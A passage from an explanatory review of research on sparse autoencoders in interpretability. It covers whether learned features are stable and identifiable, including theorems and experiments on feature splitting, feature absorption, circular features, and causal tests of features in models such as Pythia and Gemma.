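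On the synthetic data, the full version gave almost identical codes in every run. Part of the improvement comes from the design of the test. The true coefficients could be negative, so the baseline needed two opposite atoms for each feature, or 8,192 in all, but it had only 4,096.

The gain from the stronger encoder is easier to interpret. With signed codes alone, the atoms agreed closely between runs (0.935), but the supports overlapped by only 0.487. The overlap rose to 0.914 when Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that selects atoms one at a time. The dictionary was therefore good enough, and the low overlap came from the encoder. In a harder test with clustered atoms, the full version reached 0.873, compared with 0.149 for the baseline.

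### Why the improvement didn't carry over to real activations

On Pythia, signed codes increased the overlap, but each further change reduced it. The full version reconstructed the activations best but had the least stable supports, slightly less stable than the baseline's. However, the difference between matched codes, relative to their length, was smaller for the full version (0.297) than for the baseline (0.492), so the features that changed between runs probably had small coefficients.

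The vision model DINOv2 gave a similar result. The overlap was 0.519 for the baseline, 0.524 with signed codes, 0.585 with the penalty added and 0.356 with all three changes. The penalty increased the overlap here, but the version with the stronger encoder again had the best reconstruction and the lowest overlap.

Nelson and colleagues think that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle. They argue that the stronger encoder must be expressive enough, since it reconstructs real activations so well, and that training is failing to reach a common solution. Paulo and Belrose likewise attribute instability to the many local optima of the training loss.

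The results could also arise because no dictionary of this size fits Pythia's activations exactly. Many different dictionaries may then fit almost equally well, and a better optimiser could still settle on different ones in different runs. The synthetic data have an exact factorisation with 4,096 atoms and 40 active features, which the full version nearly finds, but on Pythia the same version leaves about 15% of the squared length of the activations unexplained. Nelson and colleagues allow for something like this when they say their autoencoders may be too small. It would be useful to test the stronger encoder on synthetic data with more true features than atoms, where an exact fit would also be impossible.

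More stable codes also had no clear practical benefit. In tests on Pythia, all four versions detected known concepts with accuracies between 0.906 and 0.909. The baseline was best at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier.

### Keeping the atoms close to the data

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) improves stability by restricting where the atoms can lie. Each atom is a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, so it lies in their convex hull. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would take too much computation, so Fel and colleagues average over 32,000 cluster centres instead. Training adjusts only the weights. A relaxed version lets each atom move a short distance outside the hull.

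On DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms and four runs, the relaxed version had an average cosine similarity of 0.927 between paired atoms, compared with 0.542 for TopK and 0.710 for an autoencoder with an ℓ1 penalty. It explained 89.3% of the variance in the activations, nearly the same as TopK's 89.5%.

The hull may not account for all of the stability. In the published pseudocode, the cluster centres are fixed and each atom starts at one of them. If every run uses the same centres, every run also starts from the same dictionary, whatever its seed, and this alone can raise stability. Paulo and Belrose raise this concern about an earlier study that matched features across layers, because all of its autoencoders had started from the same seed. Starting the atoms of ordinary autoencoders at the same cluster centres would show how much the hull adds.

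The archetypal atoms are also closer together. The largest cosine between two atoms in one dictionary was 0.973, compared with 0.728 for TopK. If both atoms are in use, δ in the isometry condition must be at least 0.973. Two codes that reproduce an input to within an error η are then guaranteed only to be within about 12η of each other, compared with 2η for perpendicular atoms. The dictionary could therefore be very stable while the codes are not, and Fel and colleagues' stability score would not show this because it compares only the atoms.

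### Putting the features in order

Wang and colleagues try to give the features a definite order, which ordinary training leaves arbitrary. Their ordered autoencoder reconstructs each input from the first feature alone, then from the first two, and so on, and training minimises a weighted average of the errors. The most useful features should therefore come first. Matryoshka autoencoders, an earlier design, reconstruct the input at only a few dictionary sizes.

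In a synthetic test with 100 true features in 80 dimensions, ordering raised the average cosine similarity between runs from 0.572 to 0.664, and the match with the true features from 0.479 to 0.814. In a second synthetic test, modelled on Song and colleagues' experiments, ordered autoencoders were about as stable as the best alternatives.

Wang and colleagues also state a theorem that the ordered objective recovers the true atoms, from most to least frequent, whenever the sparse factorisation is unique. A small example contradicts it. Suppose every input contains one of two features at strength 1, their atoms have a cosine of 0.9, and the one-feature and two-feature reconstructions have equal weight. With the true codes, an input containing the second feature has a squared error of 1 when only the first atom is available and 0 when both are, which averages 0.5. If we use the first atom for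 these inputs instead, the squared error is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 in both cases. The true solution therefore does not minimise this objective.

On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 atoms, the ordered autoencoder's features appeared in a similar order across runs, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8. But the average cosine similarity between paired atoms was lower than for the Matryoshka autoencoders. The ordered version was more stable than the Matryoshka version with randomly chosen sizes only up to a point between the first 1,024 and 2,048 features. On the smaller Pythia-70M, that advantage ended after about 128 features.

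## Would a stable set of features be the true one?

Suppose that a better autoencoder returned the same dictionary and codes on every run. To conclude that it had found the network's own features, we would still have to assume that:

- the network has a finite list of features;
- each activation is a sparse linear sum of their atoms;
- the dictionary has the right number of atoms, or the method doesn't need to know it;
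- the true factorisation scores best under the training criterion.

The last assumption can fail even when the best answer is unique, as when a square and an ℓ1 ball gave different axes for the same four points. Even if all four assumptions hold, we would still have to check that later layers use these features.

### A theorem that doesn't need the number of features

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that features can be unique even if nobody knows how many there are. In their model, each activation is an exact, non-negative combination of atoms, and the data meet four conditions as the number of features n grows:

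- Each activation uses at most s features, where s stays fixed.
- The average strength of a feature, when it is active, doesn't shrink towards zero.
- For any two features, the share of one's data points that also contain the other is far below 1/√n.
- The cosine between any two atoms tends to zero.

With 10,000 features, 1/√n is 1%, so far fewer than 1% of the texts about Nadal could also be about tennis.

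Low co-occurrence helps because the average of all activations containing a feature, weighted by that feature's strength, then points almost exactly along the feature's atom. That atom contributes to every term in the average, while any other atom contributes to only a few. Because the atoms are nearly perpendicular, the others' small contributions don't build up in one direction. We can't compute this average without the codes, but any alternative factorisation has to reproduce it, which limits how far its atoms can differ from the true ones.

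The theorem identifies a minimal set of features. Any rival dictionary has at least as many atoms. We can sort these atoms into groups, one for each true feature, so that a non-negative combination of the atoms in each group gives the corresponding true atom to within a small error. Under this definition, a rival dictionary can split the tennis feature into several atoms, but it can't merge it with another feature.

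However, the rival must also meet the four conditions, which exclude the obvious ways of splitting a feature. Two atoms that split the tennis texts between them would point in nearly the same direction, and two perpendicular atoms that combined to make the tennis direction would always occur together. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the wide autoencoders that split features in practice.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a training algorithm can find the features, which most uniqueness theorems do not address. Their simplified algorithm gives every neuron a fixed negative bias, so that each neuron responds to only a small fraction p of the data. If the atoms have random, normally distributed entries, p is in the right range, and there are enough neurons, then training aligns at least one neuron almost exactly with each feature's atom.

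The number of neurons required can be very large. When the s active features are equally strong, it is roughly n(1/p)ˢ, where n is the number of features. With 384 features, three of them active at a time and p = 1%, that is 384 million neurons. Chen and colleagues' simulations needed at most three neurons per feature, because in ordinary training a neuron that has learned a feature removes it from the error that the other neurons are trained to reduce. The proof leaves this effect out to keep the neurons independent. It also doesn't establish what the remaining neurons learn, so someone who didn't know the true features couldn't tell which neurons had learned them.

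The limit on co-occurrence seems to matter in practice too. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n, about 6% here. On the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, a more practical version of the algorithm produced features that were more consistent across runs than those from TopK, but less consistent than those from an ℓ1 penalty in three of four comparisons.

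### The right dictionary with the wrong codes

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive a formula for the best possible version of a simple autoencoder whose encoder is the transpose of its dictionary. They conclude that even this best version generally fails to recover the true features unless they are extremely sparse.

In one of their examples, the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the true code is (0.5, 1, 0.8). The activation is then (0.5, 0.2). An autoencoder with exactly the right atoms gives it the code (0.5, 0.2, 0), so the third feature vanishes and the first looks stronger than the second. Yet this code reproduces the activation perfectly, and with fewer features than the true one. The network lost the information when it added 1 and −0.8, and no objective based on reconstruction and sparsity could get it back. (Two of the atoms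 are linearly dependent, so the example also violates the spark condition on which Zhou and Klindt base their explanation of why autoencoders work.)

If only one feature is active at a time, nothing cancels and the codes are correct. Cui and colleagues prove that the true dictionary becomes an optimal solution as the features approach this extreme, and they state that it is the only one.

The theorems assume that no two atoms have a positive cosine. A space can hold at most twice as many such atoms as it has dimensions, so activations with 768 dimensions could have at most 1,536 features. The uniqueness claim also has an exception, because the loss it covers doesn't reward sparsity. A ReLU autoencoder with the four atoms (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) reconstructs every point in the plane exactly, but so does one whose atoms point along the diagonals. Making the true features rarer doesn't break this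 tie, but adding a penalty on active features would.

### Absorbed and merged features

A sparsity penalty can favour a wrong dictionary when one feature implies another. Let one atom stand for "starts with S" and a perpendicular one for the word "short", both of length 1. An activation for "short" is the sum of the two, so its true code is (1, 1), with an ℓ1 norm of 2. If the second atom instead points along the sum, still with length 1, the code becomes (0, 1.41). The reconstruction is still exact and the penalty is lower, but the feature for S no longer activates on "short", because the word's own feature has absorbed it.

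*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B. A feature for words starting with S detected them well overall but didn't respond to "short", which had its own active feature. Removing the "short" feature lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6 points, while removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. Across many autoencoders, the average rate of such absorption was as high as 35%, and it rose with the number of atoms and with sparsity. These rates come from one spelling task and depend on thresholds that the researchers set by hand.

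Tang, Saini and Yao (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace absorption and dead features to the training objective, which has spurious optima and doesn't determine a unique solution. They report that a technique they call feature anchoring substantially improves recovery.

A dictionary with too few atoms tends to merge correlated features, and allowing too few active features per input has a similar effect. But a merged feature isn't always a mistake. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may itself merge two correlated concepts. An autoencoder that reproduces the merger would then describe the network correctly, even though its features wouldn't match our list of concepts.

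### Does splitting ever stop?

As a dictionary grows, a broad feature often splits into several narrower ones. The split might reveal finer structure in the network, but it can also happen when no such structure exists. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with only two true features in 100 dimensions. For every penalty weight up to about 7, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed atoms had a better combination of reconstruction error and sparsity than the best two-atom dictionary.

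The atoms may not be basic units either. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 dictionary. It had only 2,304 atoms of its own and used about four of them to reconstruct each original atom, yet it explained 55% of the variance. Many of the original features may therefore be combinations of simpler ones. The test used only the dictionary, so it doesn't show whether GPT-2 computes them that way.

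Peng and colleagues argue that splitting is a temporary stage. Their uniqueness theorem from the opening section also covers dictionaries of other sizes. If the true codes use at most K features, any well-behaved dictionary with fewer atoms than the true one must use at least 2K on some input, and a well-behaved dictionary of any size must use at least K on some input. The true dictionary therefore uses unusually few features per input, although the theorem doesn't exclude larger dictionaries that also use K.

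Real autoencoders probably have too few atoms to represent every feature, so Peng and colleagues prove a second theorem for that case. An autoencoder this small must recover the most common features if it has the right sparsity and a nearly optimal loss. The guarantee covers each feature that occurs more often than some constant times the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit. It is weak in absolute terms. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the number of guaranteed features grows only as the square root of the dictionary size. For 131,072 atoms, that is 362 times a constant that the theorem leaves unknown.

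The theory predicts that a feature lost to splitting will return in a larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues tested this on embeddings, vectors that some models produce to represent whole texts, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 atoms. The table shows how often the best feature for "starts with a" was active on inputs starting with each of four longer prefixes.

| Atoms | ah | ab | ap | as |
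|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 atoms, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the broad feature on most of those inputs. The largest dictionary had both the narrow features and the broad one. The dip disappeared when the smaller autoencoders could use as many active features as the largest, so an overly strict sparsity limit may have caused much of the splitting.

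About 70% of the atoms in the autoencoders with 4,096 atoms also had a close match in every larger autoencoder. This is encouraging, but it is another form of stability, and principal component analysis gets a perfect score on the same test because its leading directions don't change when we ask for more of them. The comparison between training sets is stronger evidence, since 26% to 59% of the autoencoder atoms matched, while the median for principal components was 1%. The results fit the seed experiments, in which common features were the most stable, but they don't show that the matched atoms are the true ones.

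When features form a hierarchy, even the theorem guarantees only that we can recover when each feature is active, not its direction, because the data don't determine how much of the tennis feature the Nadal atom contains.

### Features that have no natural axes

Some concepts may not correspond to single directions. Shi and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues, who found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, each lying in a plane.

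A sparse dictionary can cover a circle with many different sets of atoms equally well, although the plane containing the circle may be unique. If one atom is active at a time, twelve atoms spaced 30 degrees apart reproduce every point with an error of at most 26% of the radius. Rotating the whole set by any angle leaves this maximum error unchanged. With 24 evenly spaced atoms it falls to 13%, and it keeps falling as the dictionary grows, so there is no size at which the atoms stop splitting into finer ones.

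Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish this kind of tiling from a description that uses a few features to span the whole curved shape. Shi and colleagues note that a circle in a plane is compatible with linear representation in a broad sense, since the plane is a linear subspace. The circle does conflict with the narrower assumption that every feature is one-dimensional.

Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary features can produce curved shapes when their activations are correlated. In their embeddings, small sets of autoencoder features reproduced the curves for dates and colour codes. A small set of features can therefore describe a curve, but other sets can too, and it is unclear whether the network forms the curve from any of them.

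### Changing the network to suit the dictionary

One can train a network to meet the assumptions. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) further trained an autoencoder with 65,536 atoms and 20 active features, using a penalty that pushed its atoms towards being perpendicular. They then froze the dictionary, inserted the autoencoder halfway through Gemma 2 2B so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the model around it. At that layer, every activation the model passes on is a sparse sum of known atoms plus a fixed offset.

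The model solved maths problems about as well with the penalty as without it. Miller and colleagues then replaced the feature for one man's name with the feature for another while the model worked through a problem. The new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% without the penalty. The strongest penalty slightly reduced side effects, but two weaker ones increased them. The test is fairly easy, because changing a name doesn't change the arithmetic.

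The atoms can't all be perpendicular at this size. Gemma 2 2B has only 2,304 dimensions, so the squared cosines between an atom and all the others must add up to at least 27 on average, whatever the penalty. Miller and colleagues prove an upper bound on the side effects of an intervention, but the bound grows with this sum, so it can't get close to zero.

With this approach, the modified model has to use the chosen features because everything downstream depends on them, but that is little evidence about the original model's features. Miller and colleagues made four versions with different penalties, and all four solved the problems about equally well. The same network may be able to adapt to several dictionaries, though the four dictionaries all started from the same autoencoder and may be quite similar.

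### Does the network use the feature?

Researchers often choose a feature because it is active when a behaviour occurs, then try to change the behaviour by editing the feature. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that knowing when a feature is active generally isn't enough to determine the effect of editing it.

This is an identifiability problem too. Suppose that the two coordinates of an activation are always equal in the data. The output could equal the first coordinate, the second or their average, and all three would fit every observation. But if we increase only the first coordinate by 1, the output rises by 1, 0 or ½ respectively. If we have the network's weights, we can use the gradient of the output to determine the effect of small edits.

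In one example, Gemma-2-9B had to complete the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature most strongly associated with the answer hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%. Across four models, gradients correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases where the removal had any effect. A regression on the activations was right in only 17% to 35%. The regression used only the last position in the text, so it predicted no change for features that were active only earlier, which probably explains much of its poor score.

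However, gradients don't single out a basis. If the gradient is (3, 1), a step of length 1 changes the output by about 3 along the first axis and about 1 along the second. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the changes are about 2.83 and −1.41. The two sets of predictions are equally accurate, so a feature can pass this test without being one of the network's own units.

Causal tests are better at finding features that don't affect the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a layer in which the direction with the most variance had no effect on the model's output after the first position in the text. An ordinary autoencoder used 593 features to represent that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

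Even an intervention benchmark can fail to distinguish learned features from nearly random ones. Korznikov and colleagues froze an autoencoder's directions at their random starting values, or kept them close, and trained the rest. On one test of causal editing, these versions scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. The frozen version performed much worse on a more demanding test, which involved controlling a specific circuit with a few features.

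### One privileged basis, or several useful ones?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that identifiability concerns what we can distinguish with the evidence, and doesn't establish which entities exist. What we can learn about a network depends on how we interact with it. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

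On this view, a basis is right relative to a set of observations and interventions. If sentiment and topic always change together in the available texts, even a method with a uniqueness guarantee will return a mixture of the two. That mixture is the correct answer for those texts, and someone who needs sentiment alone has to find texts in which it varies separately from topic. Several bases can be useful for different purposes, but each use needs evidence. Joshi and colleagues argue that predicting a behaviour successfully doesn't justify claiming to control it.

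*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a difference in research goals. The survey separates pragmatic interpretability, which is organised around practical safety tasks, from ambitious interpretability, which aims for a complete understanding of the mechanism. A privileged basis matters much more for the second.

Peng and colleagues defend a single basis most clearly. They suggest that the need for efficiency pushes sparse descriptions towards the same concepts, much as unrelated human languages all have words for "river" and "red". Different AI models might then share one set of features, with larger models learning more of it. In their largest dictionaries for two embedding models, about 11,000 of the 131,072 features in each had a counterpart in the other with a correlation of at least 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised the number to 27,000.

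That is far more agreement than one would expect if the features were arbitrary, but it covers only 8% to 21% of the dictionary. It may also arise because both models learned from human writing and Peng and colleagues analysed them with the same kind of autoencoder. A stronger test would compare methods with different training objectives. If one basis is privileged, an autoencoder trained to reconstruct activations and one trained to preserve the model's behaviour should converge on the same features as they grow. One of them assigned 593 features to the direction where the other assigned two, which suggests that they don't converge at current sizes.
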